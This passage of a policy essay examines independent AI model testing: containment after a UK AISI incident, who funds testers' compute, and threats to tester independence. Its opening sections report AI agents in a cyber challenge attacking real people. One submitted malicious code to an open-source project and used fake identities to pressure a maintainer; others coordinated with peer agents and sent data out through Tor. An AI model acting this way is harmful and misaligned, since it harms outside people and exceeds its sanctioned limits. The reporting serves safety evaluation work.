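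That kind of access carries the risk that a model under test will attack someone outside the laboratory. This happened at UK AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The models had open internet access, and the institute had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

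In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It then created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Three days after the behaviour started, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and have found no real-world harm.

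The agents did not break out of their test environment, which UK AISI had connected to the internet so that they could download tools. UK AISI had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. But this does not fully explain the attacks, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

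Other outside testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by a single evaluation partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left Claude connected. Pressure to take such risks can also come from developers. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cyber test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier company replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

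Keeping outsiders away would not solve this problem, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. Developers need better containment as well. Anthropic does not seem to have treated the UK incident as a reason to end cooperation. It told Axios that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more about what had happened (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

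### Making deep access safer

UK AISI's main response is to tighten containment. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Testers cannot rely on the model's own judgement instead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

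To prevent theft, testers can work at the developer's offices or on devices the developer monitors. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already do something similar in mergers, where a separate "clean team" examines secret documents in a closed room. Hurel and colleagues add screening of testers, passwords that expire automatically, and systems that prevent anyone from copying data out.

Some of these protections conflict with independent testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions, and having developers check testers' queries for suspicious patterns. But a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe, and the EU rules let the Commission have logging turned off. A reasonable compromise might be for a third party to keep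 the logs and open them only if it suspects theft.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that hides the data inside it even from the machine's operator. It may eventually allow testing without the developer revealing its weights or the tester revealing its questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. If it works for frontier models, developers could more safely put their weights on a public supercomputer for outsiders to test. Until then, they will probably prefer to have sensitive tests run on their own premises and chips.

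## Who supplies the compute, and whether the tester stays independent

A tester with enough compute and full access to a model may still hesitate to publish a result that its funder would dislike. Premise 5 assumes that this does not happen. The compute could come from the developer, a fund that several developers pay into, or the state, and each can put a different kind of pressure on the tester.

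| Supplier | Who chooses the tester | What the tester risks by publishing an unwelcome result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, through free credits | The developer | More credits for the next model |
| Developer, through an audit contract | The developer | Next year's contract |
| Industry fund | The fund's managers | Little from any one company, though the companies could jointly cut the fund |
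| State | The government | Its budget, its leadership or its permission to publish |

### When the developer pays

Free API credits are the simplest kind of support. $10,000 of credits is enough for about 100 long tasks with ten attempts each, and probably costs the developer less than $10,000 because it already has the chips. If the developer grants the credits in advance, whatever the results, they meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators take no payment that depends on their findings. But the tester will want more credits for the next model, and the developer can refuse, which gives the tester a reason to be lenient. A university or charity could often afford to pay full price for the credits instead. This would only partly solve the problem, because the developer also controls access to the model.

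Audit contracts are worth much more. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please its client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. They add that assessors may hold shares in a developer or later take a job there.

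Companies pay for their own financial audits, but the auditing profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality review. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI audits need similar standards. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so would probably gain from stricter standards. The argument is still sound, and recent events have made it more urgent.

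On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everything. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord therefore does not rule out a firm assessing controls that it helped to design.

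The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their controls, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess them. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to be audited every year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must retain the auditor, so here too the auditor's client is the company under audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. The ban on financial interests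 presumably does not cover the audit fee, since otherwise no developer could hire an auditor. The auditor therefore still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

Unlike the accord, the Illinois law has penalties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits may not need much compute. Skadden describes them as checks on whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls to do so, and an auditor could do much of that with documents and interviews. Expertise may be harder to find than compute. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build auditing capacity, and by December 2026 only about 13 months remained.

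### A fund paid for by industry

Koivula and Tlaie want to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Under their plan, published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025, the leading companies would pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year. If all six signatories of the accord did so, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million a year, compared with UK AISI's budget of about $80 million.

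An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate those who work with only one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran independently, is a partial precedent.

This plan would improve on audit contracts, because no single company could punish an assessor by hiring someone else. But developers might all prefer tests that are quick, narrow and unlikely to delay a release, and the plan gives industry a say in the assessors' qualifications and methods. If contributions are voluntary, the companies could also cut them together after a run of bad results, so a levy set by law would be safer.

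The fund would not solve the access problem either. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a company could pay its full share and still refuse to give them a version of its model without safeguards. The fund would do more for independence if joining it also required companies to accept standard terms of access.

### What the UK supplies

Testers funded by the state don't depend on developers' money. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two further reasons for government testing: governments can provide publicly accountable evaluations, and only they can test for some national security risks, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

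The UK has also promised its institute compute. In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds UK AISI, guaranteed the institute its own track on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the country's public AI supercomputers (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025). UK AISI decides how to use its capacity, so it does not need approval for each project. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion.

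Isambard-AI, AIRR's largest machine, has 5,444 chips, which would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours if they all ran for a year. A grant of one million GPU-hours is therefore about 2% of the machine's annual capacity. The comparison of four model designs on The Well, which took 3,840 chip-hours, would use less than 0.01% of that capacity. Even a small share of Isambard-AI could support a lot of research on open-weight models, though not on closed ones.

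DSIT (2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain current operations. That is a 9% cut, and inflation will further reduce what the money can buy. DSIT describes the figures as a guide and can move money between programmes. But if tests keep getting longer and harder to build, this budget will probably pay for fewer of them.

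Public money also brings a conflict of interest. DSIT wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and its roadmap cites a partnership with Anthropic as an early success of the department's Sovereign AI Unit. UK AISI, which is also part of DSIT, tests Anthropic's models. Despite the partnership, it published its report on the July incident, which covered both Mythos 5's attacks and the institute's own mistakes.

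Academic auditors can apply for AIRR, but their projects fit its open calls poorly. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, from the UK's main public research funder, offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, and university staff at lecturer level or above can lead a project. But applications must match priorities such as fusion energy, medical research and AI for scientific discovery, and model testing is not one of them. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) was also for AI in science. An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was more promising because it included fundamental AI research and AI for defence and national security.

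An academic with a new testing method might succeed by presenting it as fundamental research, but someone who only wanted to check a company's claims would have a weaker case. UKRI provides computing time but no money, so a successful applicant would still need other funding to pay the API fees for any closed model.

The selection process seems reasonably independent. Applicants score one another's proposals, and UKRI chooses partly at random among those that score well, though UKRI and DSIT make the final decision. They can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs.

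### What the US supplies to researchers

NAIRR, the research programme that a federal task force was still designing in 2022, began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, with other federal agencies and 28 private-sector partners that contribute computing power, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

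In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up an operations centre. NSF expects the centre to run a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train and support users. The call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), ruled out using the award to buy or operate the machines that researchers use for their projects. The centre should make existing chips easier to use, but the award does not pay for more of them.

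It is hard to tell how much of NAIRR goes to safety testing. One of its four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust", but NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives no figure for safety work. Of the five projects it highlights, one studied whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another helps researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The other three are about crop pests, cancer treatment and whether AI can untie knots. The two relevant projects could improve testing methods, but neither appears to check a developer's claims about a frontier model. Because NSF chose which projects to highlight, they are a poor guide to the share of safety work across NAIRR.

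NAIRR's reliance on private partners also complicates testers' independence. NSF's call for proposals says partners' representatives are "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". A researcher who wanted to test a partner's model on that partner's computing power might therefore need the partner's agreement. In the 2020 case for academic compute, one reason for preferring government funding was to avoid relying on corporate donations.

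In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to advance a bill that would write NAIRR into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, as saying that as the computing power needed for training grows, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". This is mainly an argument for keeping universities involved in AI research. Testing would benefit indirectly, from better methods and more people who know how to use them.

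There are also good objections to public research compute, at least as a way of supporting testing:

- It cannot keep up with the industry. The UK roadmap promises up to £2 billion by 2030, but says that the largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone. This matters less for testing than for training.
- The machines wear out or become obsolete. In July 2025, most of the UK's public research systems had less than 18 months left, so a government that buys chips has to keep buying them.
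- Governments have other uses for the machines. The UK announced AIRR's £300 million first phase at its 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, but its recent open calls have favoured science.
- API credits might do more for people who test closed models. The operations centre's $7 million a year would pay for 700 rounds of testing at $10,000 each.

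The last objection is the strongest for tests that only need inference. It does not apply to researchers who retrain models or study their internals.

### The US government's own tester

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the budget of CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. If CAISSI spent all of it on audits at the most limited level that Brundage and colleagues describe, it could afford 16 to 33 a year.

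Congress has considered giving it more. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced another Obernolte bill, which would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In November the centre was still getting $10 million.

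Roll Call also describes a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that would write CAISSI and NAIRR into law while overriding many state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft could give federal testers a firmer legal basis but also remove the audits that Illinois requires.

The centre's independence has become a bigger worry than its budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has had no permanent leader for months. The government fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned a few months later. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

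Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both may be right, but a centre with $100 million that cannot publish its findings would be less useful to the public than a smaller one that can. It is unclear whether the White House ordered the halt to publication, which began before the new reporting arrangement became public.

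Premise 5 therefore does not automatically hold for any supplier, including the state. Britain and the United States both fund their testers publicly, yet one institute publishes embarrassing results and the other has gone quiet. A tester's independence depends at least as much on secure funding, protection from dismissal and the right to publish as on who pays for its compute.

Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could test models at some distance from politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes them as outside assessors for a classified government programme that measures models' cyber abilities. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the programme's standards and decides which models meet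 them. The research centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers' money. But they depend on government contracts, and the Defense Department would choose which of them qualified. Since the benchmarks are classified, outsiders would also have little chance to check the assessors' work.
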